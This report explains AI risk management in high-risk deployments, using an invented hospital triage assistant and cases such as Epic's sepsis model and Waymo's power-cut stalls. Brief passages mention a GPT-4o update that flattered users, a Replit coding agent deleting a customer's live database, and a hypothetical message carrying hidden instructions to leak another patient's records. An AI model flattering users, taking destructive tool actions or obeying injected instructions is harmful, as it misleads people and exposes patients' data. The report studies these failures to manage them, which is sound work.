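# Managing the risks of AI in high-risk deployments when harms are hard to forecast

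## What risk management is and what makes a deployment high-risk

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong in an organisation's activities, judging how likely and how bad each outcome would be, and deciding what to do about it. Banks, airlines, nuclear plant operators, medical device makers and insurers have each developed their own methods over decades. Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from all of them, because AI is now used in work where a mistake can injure someone, lose a great deal of money or stop a service that people depend on. The older methods work best when engineers know roughly how a system fails, but companies often have to make decisions about using an AI system before anyone knows how it will fail.

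### A hospital example and the basic terms

An invented example will help explain the terms. A hospital group receives 100,000 messages a month from its patients, mostly about appointments, prescriptions and test results. Of these, 1,000 are urgent, meaning the patient needs a clinician within hours. The group buys an AI assistant from a software vendor. The vendor built the assistant on its own large language model, a program that has learned to read and write ordinary prose from very large amounts of text. The assistant sorts every message into an urgent or a routine queue, and nurses read the urgent queue first. A routine message in the urgent queue takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. The most serious failure is an urgent message in the routine queue, because it may sit unread until the next day.

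The vendor is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The hospital group is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services.

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. One hazard here is that the assistant tends to mark a message as routine when the patient describes a heart attack as bad indigestion. Harm is the injury or loss itself, such as lasting heart damage in a patient whom nobody called back. The hazard can exist for months without causing harm if those patients also happen to ring for an ambulance.

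Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) break likelihood down into how many people face the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose 1,000 patients a month send urgent messages that an AI assistant sorts, so all 1,000 face the hazard of being marked as routine. If the assistant does this to 2% of the messages, there are 20 hazardous events. If nurses working through the routine queue find 15 of those in time, five patients a month still wait too long.

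The danger to those five is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. It is acceptable only if it falls within the group's risk tolerance, the level of risk the group has decided in advance to accept. If the board had set its limit at one such patient a month, the group would have to add safeguards or withhold the assistant. Deciding in advance matters because a board that has already seen the figure will be tempted to set its limit at five.

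### The process in ISO 31000

The usual order of work comes from ISO 31000, the general guideline that ISO wrote for organisations of every kind, ISO's *Risk management* (2018).

Risk management begins with scope, context and criteria. The hospital group writes down what the assistant is for, which clinics and languages it covers, who reads the queues at night, and how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey of unsolved problems at each stage of the process, argues that organisations must also work out unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and finds that most do not do so systematically. For example, patients who get used to quick replies might start sending a message instead of calling an ambulance.

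The group then identifies risks by listing their sources, the events that could follow, the safeguards already in place and the possible consequences. The list might include misspelt messages, parents writing on behalf of children, a network failure, and a vendor update that changes how the assistant sorts.

In the analysis, staff estimate how likely each event is and how serious its consequences would be. ISO uses "likelihood" broadly, to include measured frequencies, calculated probabilities and experts' opinions expressed in words. Staff must also examine the safeguards, because ISO warns that a control may not have its assumed effect. Nurses who come to trust the sorting, for example, may skim the routine queue and find fewer than 15 messages out of 20.

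In evaluation, the group compares the results with the criteria it set at the start. If a risk is too high, the group moves on to treatment, where it changes the system, adds a safeguard, passes the cost to an insurer or drops the project. It may also decide to accept the risk. Monitoring and review continue for as long as the system runs, since risks appear and change with circumstances. Staff can return to any earlier step because of what they learn. Throughout, the group consults the people concerned and keeps records.

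### Two definitions of risk, and whose losses count

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be good or bad. Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues took their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gave Guide 51 priority for the content, reasoning that it suits settings where protecting life comes first.

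Suppose the hospital group buys insurance against claims over missed messages. That makes its finances safer and so reduces one effect of uncertainty on its objectives. The risk by Guide 51's definition is unchanged, because the same five patients a month still wait too long. Guide 51 also ranks safer design first among remedies, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the hospital, a safer design might let the assistant move messages up the queue but never down. A guard might be a simple rule that sends every mention of chest pain to a nurse. Information for users might be a notice telling patients to phone in an emergency.

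Hospitals using ISO 31000 can account for harm to patients. The standard counts anyone affected by a decision as a stakeholder and advises organisations to involve them, and any hospital will list patient safety among its objectives. But harm to patients then counts because the hospital listed their safety as an objective. A firm that named only revenue and legal compliance as its objectives could follow the same steps and treat an injured customer mainly as a possible lawsuit. Guidance for company boards often combines losses to the company with harm to others. For example, Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management*, which introduces a draft framework for boards and investors, covers regulatory, competitive and reputational damage to the company as well as harm to people and society. A combined list is workable as long as each entry shows who would bear the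 loss.

The two documents also differ on who sets the limit on risk. Under ISO 31000, top management decides how much risk the organisation may take. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society", which is a vaguer test but does not let the organisation that profits set its own limit.

Guide 51 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition doesn't easily cover a wrongly refused loan or a leaked medical record, both of which AI systems can cause. For AI, it makes sense to keep measuring risk by probability and severity, but to define harm more broadly as actual injury or loss to people, organisations or society.

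### Guidance written for AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) for organisations that build or use AI. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) classes it as voluntary and non-binding. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It covers the individual system in more detail than ISO 31000 does. Ziosi and colleagues note that NIST asks organisations to specify the system's purpose, its stakeholders and the relevant features of its setting, and provides for separate profiles in sectors such as finance and healthcare.

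ISO/IEC 23894 is a companion to ISO 31000. It follows the older standard clause by clause, adding advice on AI where the committee thought it necessary, and its annexes list common objectives and sources of risk and match the risk management process to the life cycle of an AI system, according to the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026). The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists the sources of risk, which include the level of automation, the complexity of the environment and a lack of transparency. "Level of automation", for instance, should prompt the hospital group to ask whether a nurse sees every message or only those in the urgent queue.

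ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers the whole organisation's policies, objectives and processes for meeting those objectives, in a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) leaves it out of its detailed comparison of risk standards because risk management is only one component of such a system. Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO does not allow for ISO 31000. The hospital group can therefore learn something from a vendor's certificate about how the vendor is managed, but very little about how many urgent messages the assistant misses.

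Revisions are under way, but little had changed in substance by mid-2026. NIST is preparing a new version of its framework, after the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. ISO/IEC 23894 was still in its first edition, published in February 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). There is a 2026 edition of 42001, but BSI, the British standards body, describes it in *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026) as the European and UK adoption of the 2023 text, with no change to requirements or guidance. ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 31000, and its schedule lists 1 March 2026 as the end of the comment period on the committee draft.

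The larger difficulty is that 23894 and 42001, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as scoring loan applications. A language model that sorts messages can also draft replies or answer medical questions. In 2024 China's standards body proposed a supplement, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). Its gap analysis found that 23894 lacks objectives and sources of risk for generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or sound), that 42001 lacks controls for it, and that no existing ISO standard identifies who is responsible for which generative AI risks. ISO/IEC's draft of the same title (2026) went to committee members in May 2026. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) gives new guidance on risk management for devices that use machine learning,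 but it expressly excludes those that use large language models or generative AI, so the hospital group could not rely on it for this assistant.

### What makes a deployment high-risk

High risk is a property of how AI is used, not of the model itself. The language model behind the hospital's assistant could also write the staff newsletter, where its worst mistakes would cause only embarrassment. Laws and financial supervisors define their own risk classes and attach duties to them, but a few features largely determine the classification in any such scheme.

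The most obvious factor that makes a deployment high-risk is the severity of the possible harm, especially when it is irreversible. A hospital can rebook a lost appointment, but it cannot undo a stroke. Scale also matters because it exposes more people to the hazard. A tired nurse misjudges some of the messages on one shift, while an AI assistant that fails to recognise one way of describing chest pain will misjudge such messages all month in every clinic that uses it.

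The other features make harm harder to avoid or limit. One is speed. The assistant sorts a message in seconds, and when a condition needs treatment within hours, there is little time for anyone to check the decision. Patients also cannot easily avoid the assistant. They did not choose it, may not know it exists, and have no other hospital to write to if theirs is the only one nearby. Some are old, frightened or writing in a second language, which makes them less able to notice that something has gone wrong and phone instead. Lastly, there may be little chance to correct errors. A nurse will notice a false alarm as soon as they open the message, but a missed emergency looks like every other item in the routine queue.

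Deployers can change these features without changing the model. If nurses read every message within two hours and used the assistant only to decide which to read first, the same error rate would cause far less harm.

### High stakes and poor knowledge

A deployment can be high-risk without being hard to predict. A power cut in an operating theatre could kill a patient, but hospital engineers have records of how often the supply fails and how long a generator takes to start. They can therefore manage the risk mostly by calculating which safeguards they need and paying for them. The newsletter is the reverse case, because nobody can foresee every mistake the model will make, but those mistakes would do little harm.

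ISO defines uncertainty as a lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood, a definition that ERA, the European Union's rail agency, reproduces in its glossary. The ISO 31000 process can hide that lack of information because a likelihood may be either a measurement or an opinion. A risk register can list both the power cut and the missed heart attack as "unlikely", even if the first rating is based on twenty years of records and the second on a manager's opinion. ISO tells organisations to take the limits of their information into account, but a one-word entry has no room to record them.

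Safeguards should be in proportion to the possible harm. If a deployer knows too little to predict the harm, it should also find out more, and keep its commitment small and reversible in the meantime. The hospital group could run the assistant for three months while nurses go on sorting every message themselves, and then compare the results. That would teach the group about the assistant's failures without putting any patient at risk from its sorting. Having nurses read every message within two hours would lower the stakes but teach the group much less about how the assistant fails. A deployment that is both high-risk and hard to predict needs both kinds of response. ISO has drafted separate guidance for emerging risks, *Risk management — Guidelines for managing emerging risk to enhance resilience* (2023). As its title indicates, the aim is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover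 from trouble.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 observes that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from "recognized hazards". Risk analysis, evaluation and treatment likewise apply only to hazards that someone has identified.

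## Why AI harms are hard to foresee before deployment

People miss hazards in AI systems partly because a system can pass every test and still fail on the next case, and partly because patients, nurses, vendors and other software change what they do after testing ends. In the best-documented failures, much of the warning was also available, but the organisation had not looked for it.

### Inputs and uses that nobody can list

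An engineer who has tested a bridge at 40 and 50 tonnes can be fairly confident about 45, because steel responds smoothly to load. An AI assistant's responses do not vary so smoothly with wording. If a patient writes a 20-word message with three reasonable choices for each word, there are about 3.5 billion versions of the same complaint. At 100,000 messages a month, the hospital group would need about 2,900 years to receive them all. The assistant might sort "tightness in my chest" correctly and "my bra feels too tight today" wrongly, so testing the first phrase would reveal little about the second.

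Streets also present hazards in more forms than anyone could list in advance, even when the hazards are as familiar to drivers as roadworks and floods. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven more than 100 million miles by the end of 2025. In November 2026, California still ordered its cars off the freeways after "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A day later, the company paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

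People also find new uses for AI systems after they are built. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, give the example of sentiment classifiers, programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Developers first built them to assess product reviews, and other people later used them to predict suicidal intent. Testing on reviews would not have measured how often such a program misses someone at risk of suicide.

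### Cases that change after testing

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a system's tests and those it handles in use. The COVID-19 pandemic caused a large one. Epic Systems, a US vendor of health-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that alerts staff when it scores a patient as being at high risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can destroy organs. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right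 because the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses had to deal with all of them.

Smaller changes are harder to spot. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a search for shifts in hospital records that could disrupt clinical AI. Two hospitals had upgraded their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, but the researchers found no shift there. They found shifts at another hospital, from changes in how many tests doctors ordered for heart failure and blood clots. A manager trying to foresee threats would probably have listed the new troponin test and left out the doctors' ordering habits.

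### Models that test alike and behave differently

Even a deployer that knows how conditions will change may be unable to tell which model will still work well. Training adjusts a model until its answers match those in the training data, and many different models can match them equally well. If the test data resemble the training data, the test cannot show which of these models will work after the change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

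In one experiment, researchers trained several models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. The models differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point, and they scored almost the same on ordinary test images. Their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. How well a clinic's model worked with a new camera would therefore depend partly on chance.

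The same could happen with the hospital's messages. Suppose urgent messages contain more spelling mistakes because people in distress type fast. One version of the assistant relies on the symptoms and another relies partly on the mistakes, but both catch 98% of urgent messages in testing. Then patients start dictating to their phones, the mistakes disappear, and the second version misses more emergencies. D'Amour and colleagues recommended stress tests, in which testers deliberately alter the cases. A tester could correct the spelling and see whether the sorting changes, but only if someone has thought to test for spelling.

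### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. For each stay, they compared the model's scores from before sepsis began with what happened to the patient.

The Michigan team's main measure was the chance that the model would score a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With the alert cut-off set at a score of six, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would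 have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients whom Epic's sepsis prediction model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time and whom it might have helped. It flagged about 38 hospital stays for each of these patients.

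The gap between the two sets of figures came largely from how Epic defined sepsis. It used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore predicted when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and its inputs included their antibiotic orders. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The model achieved 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted, and 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. When scores that came after a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment were also excluded, the figure fell to 0.47, no better than chance.

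Epic disputed the Michigan results, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Later studies supported the Michigan results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three of them and reported a combined score of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero.

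In 2022 Epic released a second version, which it adjusts to each hospital's past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in use at four health systems, where it scored 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no usable prediction that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

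Epic could have foreseen the main flaw, since it knew that its definition of onset depended on what clinicians did. Hospitals knew less about the proprietary model, but they could have tested it on their own past records or scored patients for a few months without showing clinicians the results. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them locally. Hospitals that did so were relying on a performance figure measured on other hospitals' patients, using Epic's definition of sepsis. But no check in 2018 could have revealed how many alerts the pandemic would set off.

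### People, shared models, updates and agents

A test of a model's alerts does not measure how people will respond to them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to workload and alert fatigue as to the model's errors. Patients may also change what they write. If they learn that the words "chest pain" bring a quick reply, some will add them to a prescription request, so the urgent queue will fill up and nurses will take longer to reach real emergencies. The hospital's test messages would not show this, because they came from people who had no reason to write that way.

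Sharing a model can also lead to common-cause failure, in which several systems or safeguards fail together for the same reason. Suppose two nurses each independently misjudge 2% of a hospital's 1,000 urgent messages a month. Both will misjudge the same message only 0.04% of the time, or less than once a month on average. If a model with the same error rate reads the messages first and a copy of it reads them second, the copy will probably misjudge the same 20 messages. A product from another vendor may give no more protection if it is built on the same underlying model. The pandemic had a similar effect across hospitals. Four health systems were using Epic's model when its alerts surged, although the effect varied among the smaller hospitals.

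Vendors also change their products after customers have tested them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release had measured flattery. Improvements can also cause problems. Michigan set its alert cut-off at six for the first version of Epic's model. In the second version, the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that kept its old cut-off would have flagged many more patients than it intended.

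The last difficulty arises with AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. Suppose the hospital group lets its assistant cancel duplicate appointments. If the booking system cancels a patient's transport whenever an appointment disappears, the patient could lose transport for the appointment that remains. Both programs would be working as intended, so testing each one alone would not reveal the hazard. Agents have already caused damage through their tools, as when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. Ziosi and colleagues point out that organisations have no standard way to list the outside components a system depends on, so they can miss hazards where those components interact.

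### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for a response.

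The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator. The 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. One car blocked the road to the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it. Another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., because the stranded cars were still in the streets.

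Some of the numbers are uncertain. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported over 1,500 stalled cars, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo told the regulator that emergency crews had moved two cars by hand, while the city counted at least four such incidents. The city also acknowledged that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

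KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That could be enough on most days but far too few in a power cut. In a hypothetical example, if every car sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer, the work keeps 50 people busy. If 800 of the cars start sending a request every five minutes, the work needs nearly 200 people. With 70, the queue keeps growing, and each waiting car holds up others. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it adjusts staffing to demand, but on the evening of the power cut, demand rose faster than staffing.

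Much of what went wrong when Waymo's robotaxis stalled after a San Francisco power outage was foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Axios (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* (Mexico Business News) reports that city officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars blocking traffic before August 2023. In June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

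Waymo did not foresee how scale would affect one of its safeguards. It had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Asking a person is sensible when one car is unsure, but on 20 December hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask, so the power cut both created the danger and overwhelmed the safeguard.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts and changed how it staffs large incidents, but the next failures had other causes. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 of its cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, as KQED reported, and the floods followed in November.

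### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to stop. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but an indicator misled the operators into thinking it had closed, and they cut back the cooling water that the reactor needed. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

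Other researchers answered by studying organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews trained constantly, checked one another's work, and had a duty to halt flights if they saw a danger, down to the most junior sailor on deck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many more near-accidents than the safety record suggested, and largely sided with Perrow.

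Perrow's theory mostly fits the power cut. Dark signals, remote workers, a telephone hotline and fire engines affected one another within minutes, and a safeguard made things worse. But a simple calculation of requests per worker would have exposed the weakness, and the theory is about interactions that nobody can work out beforehand. It fits the sepsis model poorly, because that model was wrong in the same way every day, without any chain of events. The hospital's assistant falls in between. Nobody can fully trace why it sorts a message as it does, but a message can wait an hour without harm. The group would lose that slack if it let the assistant act on messages as well as sort them.

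Research on high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, describes habits that an AI deployer can copy. When Michigan's nurses reported too many alerts, the hospital switched the alerts off within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. Waymo received a similar warning in June 2025, and its hotline failed again in December. But carrier crews know their equipment well and see most of their mistakes at once. An AI vendor can replace a hospital's model overnight, and a nurse may never learn that an urgent message is in the routine queue. When errors stay hidden, a deployer has to build ways to find them before it can learn from them.

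### Collingridge's dilemma and failures of imagination

David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is built into so much else that changing it is slow and expensive.

The second half of this dilemma applies to software too, because the work routines built around it are often harder to change than the software itself. Waymo began updating its whole fleet within days of the power cut. But hospitals had built staff routines around Epic's alerts, and many kept the original model for years after a better one came out. How easily the hospital group can withdraw the assistant will depend mostly on whether it still has nurses who can sort 100,000 messages a month by hand.

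Boyarskaya and colleagues put more of the blame on people. They suspect that developers often miss harms they could have imagined, and they call these "failures of imagination", a phrase from the writer Arthur C. Clarke. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, began requiring authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. The three researchers read 35 of the papers. Many authors considered only mass disasters or damage to companies, blamed any harm on future users, or declared theoretical work exempt. Some said outright that their work would cause no harm. The researchers add that checklists may not help, because a general list can narrow what people think to look for.

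The review is small, does not report how common each fault was, and covers researchers rather than companies deploying products. Its argument still fits the two cases better than Collingridge's. Epic knew how it had dated the onset of sepsis, and San Francisco's dispatchers knew that Waymo's hotline did not always work. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, add that such harms arise from how a system and the society around it interact, which is one reason to ask nurses and dispatchers, as well as engineers, about possible harms. Collingridge's point applies more strongly to patients learning to write "chest pain", because patients cannot say how they will behave around a system that does not exist yet.

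### Assessments that go out of date

A sound assessment can still become wrong as AI improves. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that large language models solved fewer than one in ten of a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. An accurate assessment in 2021 that language models could not do difficult mathematics would have been out of date four years later.

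A more capable model can weaken safeguards that rely on the model being unable to do something, even though it may well make fewer sorting mistakes. Suppose the hospital group decided in early 2025 that nurses need not check the assistant's draft replies, because the drafts were so clumsy that nobody would send one unread. A year later, the risk register would still list that clumsiness as a safeguard, but the drafts would read like a doctor's letters, and a tired nurse might send one that was wrong.

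### How much of the risk is familiar

Some practitioners think the difficulty of foreseeing AI harms is overstated. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% of an expert panel, assembled by the journal and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), thought organisations were not expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. Many of them cited the speed of change. But David Hardoon, chief executive of Aboitiz Data Innovation, said that "the majority of risks are not AI-specific", and gave data governance as an example. David Polgar, founder of All Tech Is Human, said that people see AI through a "mystical newness lens" when it mostly raises old problems of copyright, data protection and false advertising. Another panellist, Shilpa Prasad of LG Nova, disagreed and called the risks of AI systems "in many ways unique". The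 panel was a selected group, so the percentage is weak evidence, but the argument that most AI risks are familiar still needs an answer.

Ordinary data checks, local trials and capacity planning would have prevented much of the trouble in the Epic and Waymo cases. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis, a kind of data problem that statisticians have known about for decades. Waymo ran short of people to answer requests, as a call centre might. This evidence may be biased, though, because investigators can explain familiar failures more easily than strange ones, and the failures they can explain are the ones that become well documented.

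The argument applies less well when a familiar harm happens in a new way. Hospitals have long had rules against leaking medical records, which they enforce by controlling who can open each file. An assistant with access to those files might receive a message that reads like a patient's but contains instructions to send out someone else's records, and it might follow them without breaking any access rule. Good data governance also would not reveal which of two models with equal test scores relies on spelling mistakes, or what next month's update will change. The hospital group can use ordinary checks to confirm that its test messages are accurate, recent and drawn from every clinic, but these checks cannot show how the assistant will sort a message from a patient who describes a heart attack in words nobody has tested.

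## Assigning responsibility and sorting AI uses by consequence

Ordinary checks happen only if someone knows that a system is in use and has the job of checking it. Organisations therefore usually start with an inventory of the AI systems they use. They name the people responsible for each system, then sort the uses so that the most dangerous ones get the most attention.

### What to record for each use

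The hospital group needs an inventory entry more detailed than "AI assistant, patient messages." A useful entry states what the assistant is for and what it must not do, such as answer medical questions. It lists the records the assistant can read, the actions it can take, and the person responsible for it. It also specifies when a nurse reviews the assistant's work and how staff will sort messages if it stops. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance for US bank examiners, has a similar list that also covers who may use the system and what might require the bank to suspend it.

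In *Where to look for generative AI risks*, Stackpole reports advice to also record the underlying model and how staff write and maintain the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a language model before it reads a user's message. If the message assistant, the appointments chatbot and a drafting tool all use the same model, one faulty update could disrupt all three. The group can see that risk in advance only if all three entries name the model.

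### AI that the inventory misses

Some AI arrives inside software the organisation already owns. The hospital group may have bought its appointments system without AI in 2019, and a routine update may since have added a feature that predicts which patients will miss appointments. Nobody decided to buy AI, so nobody added an entry for the feature.

Staff also bring in tools themselves. A nurse might use a personal chatbot account to translate a message written in Polish. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says an inventory should include browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools outside the company network. It argues that a company also needs evidence that staff follow its policy against unapproved tools, because the policy itself is only an instruction.

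The group can look for AI uses missing from its inventory in the hospital's other records. Network logs will show traffic to AI companies, expense claims may include chatbot subscriptions, and vendors' release notes may mention new features. The group can also compare the inventory with the finance department's list of software suppliers. If the hospital pays for 300 products and the inventory covers 12, someone should ask the vendors of the other 288 whether their products contain AI. None of these checks would catch a nurse using a chatbot on her own phone over a mobile connection. She might mention it if asked, but probably not if the last person who admitted doing so got a warning. The group will learn more if it asks without threatening punishment, and she would no longer need the chatbot if the group provided an approved translation tool.

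### The people who run, check and audit a system

Most large companies divide responsibility among three groups, an arrangement the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who run a system and are responsible for its risks. In the hospital group, they are the head nurse of the messaging service and the IT staff who maintain the assistant. The second line is a risk or clinical safety team, which sets rules, tests the system and challenges what the first line reports. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and examines the work of the other two.

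Suppose the head nurse reports that the assistant catches 98% of urgent messages, a figure from the vendor. The safety team runs the assistant on 1,000 past messages that nurses judged urgent and counts the misses itself. The auditors review this test rather than repeat it, checking whether the safety team chose the messages independently, whether it tested the version now in use, and whether anyone acted on the misses.

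The three lines model worked poorly in some banks that adopted it. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It had become unclear who was responsible for what, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people making the money. With three groups, each can assume that another has dealt with a problem.

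Naming one person for each system reduces that danger. American Banker asks whether a bank could name the individual, rather than the committee or function, accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes. That person also needs a budget and the power to change the system, or the company will only have picked someone to blame. A clinic with ten staff cannot fill three lines of defense, but someone other than the person responsible for the AI assistant can still check the results, perhaps a nurse from another clinic.

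### The board and the power to stop a system

The board sets the risk tolerance, such as at most one patient a month waiting too long. It should also approve the most dangerous uses itself and regularly see figures on how they perform. It cannot do this for every AI feature in the hospital, which is one reason to sort them by consequence.

The people who will see trouble first should have the power to stop a system. If a nurse on the night shift finds three emergencies in the routine queue, she should be able to switch the assistant off without waiting for a committee. If the stop proves needless, staff will have had to sort messages by hand, and the group receives about 3,300 a day, but a night of extra work is less serious than a missed heart attack. Restarting can be harder, and might require both the head nurse and the safety team to agree that they understand what went wrong.

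The inventory should also record whether the hospital can turn the assistant off itself or has to ask the vendor. If only the vendor can turn it off, a nurse with permission to stop the system may be unable to do so when the vendor's office is closed.

### How banks learned to check their models

Banks have the longest experience of assigning this kind of responsibility for software that makes predictions. They list, validate and monitor the quantitative models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. It became much stricter after the financial crisis of 2008. According to American Banker, banks before the crisis trusted models that underestimated how many investments would lose value together in a panic, and few people inside the banks were in a position to challenge those models.

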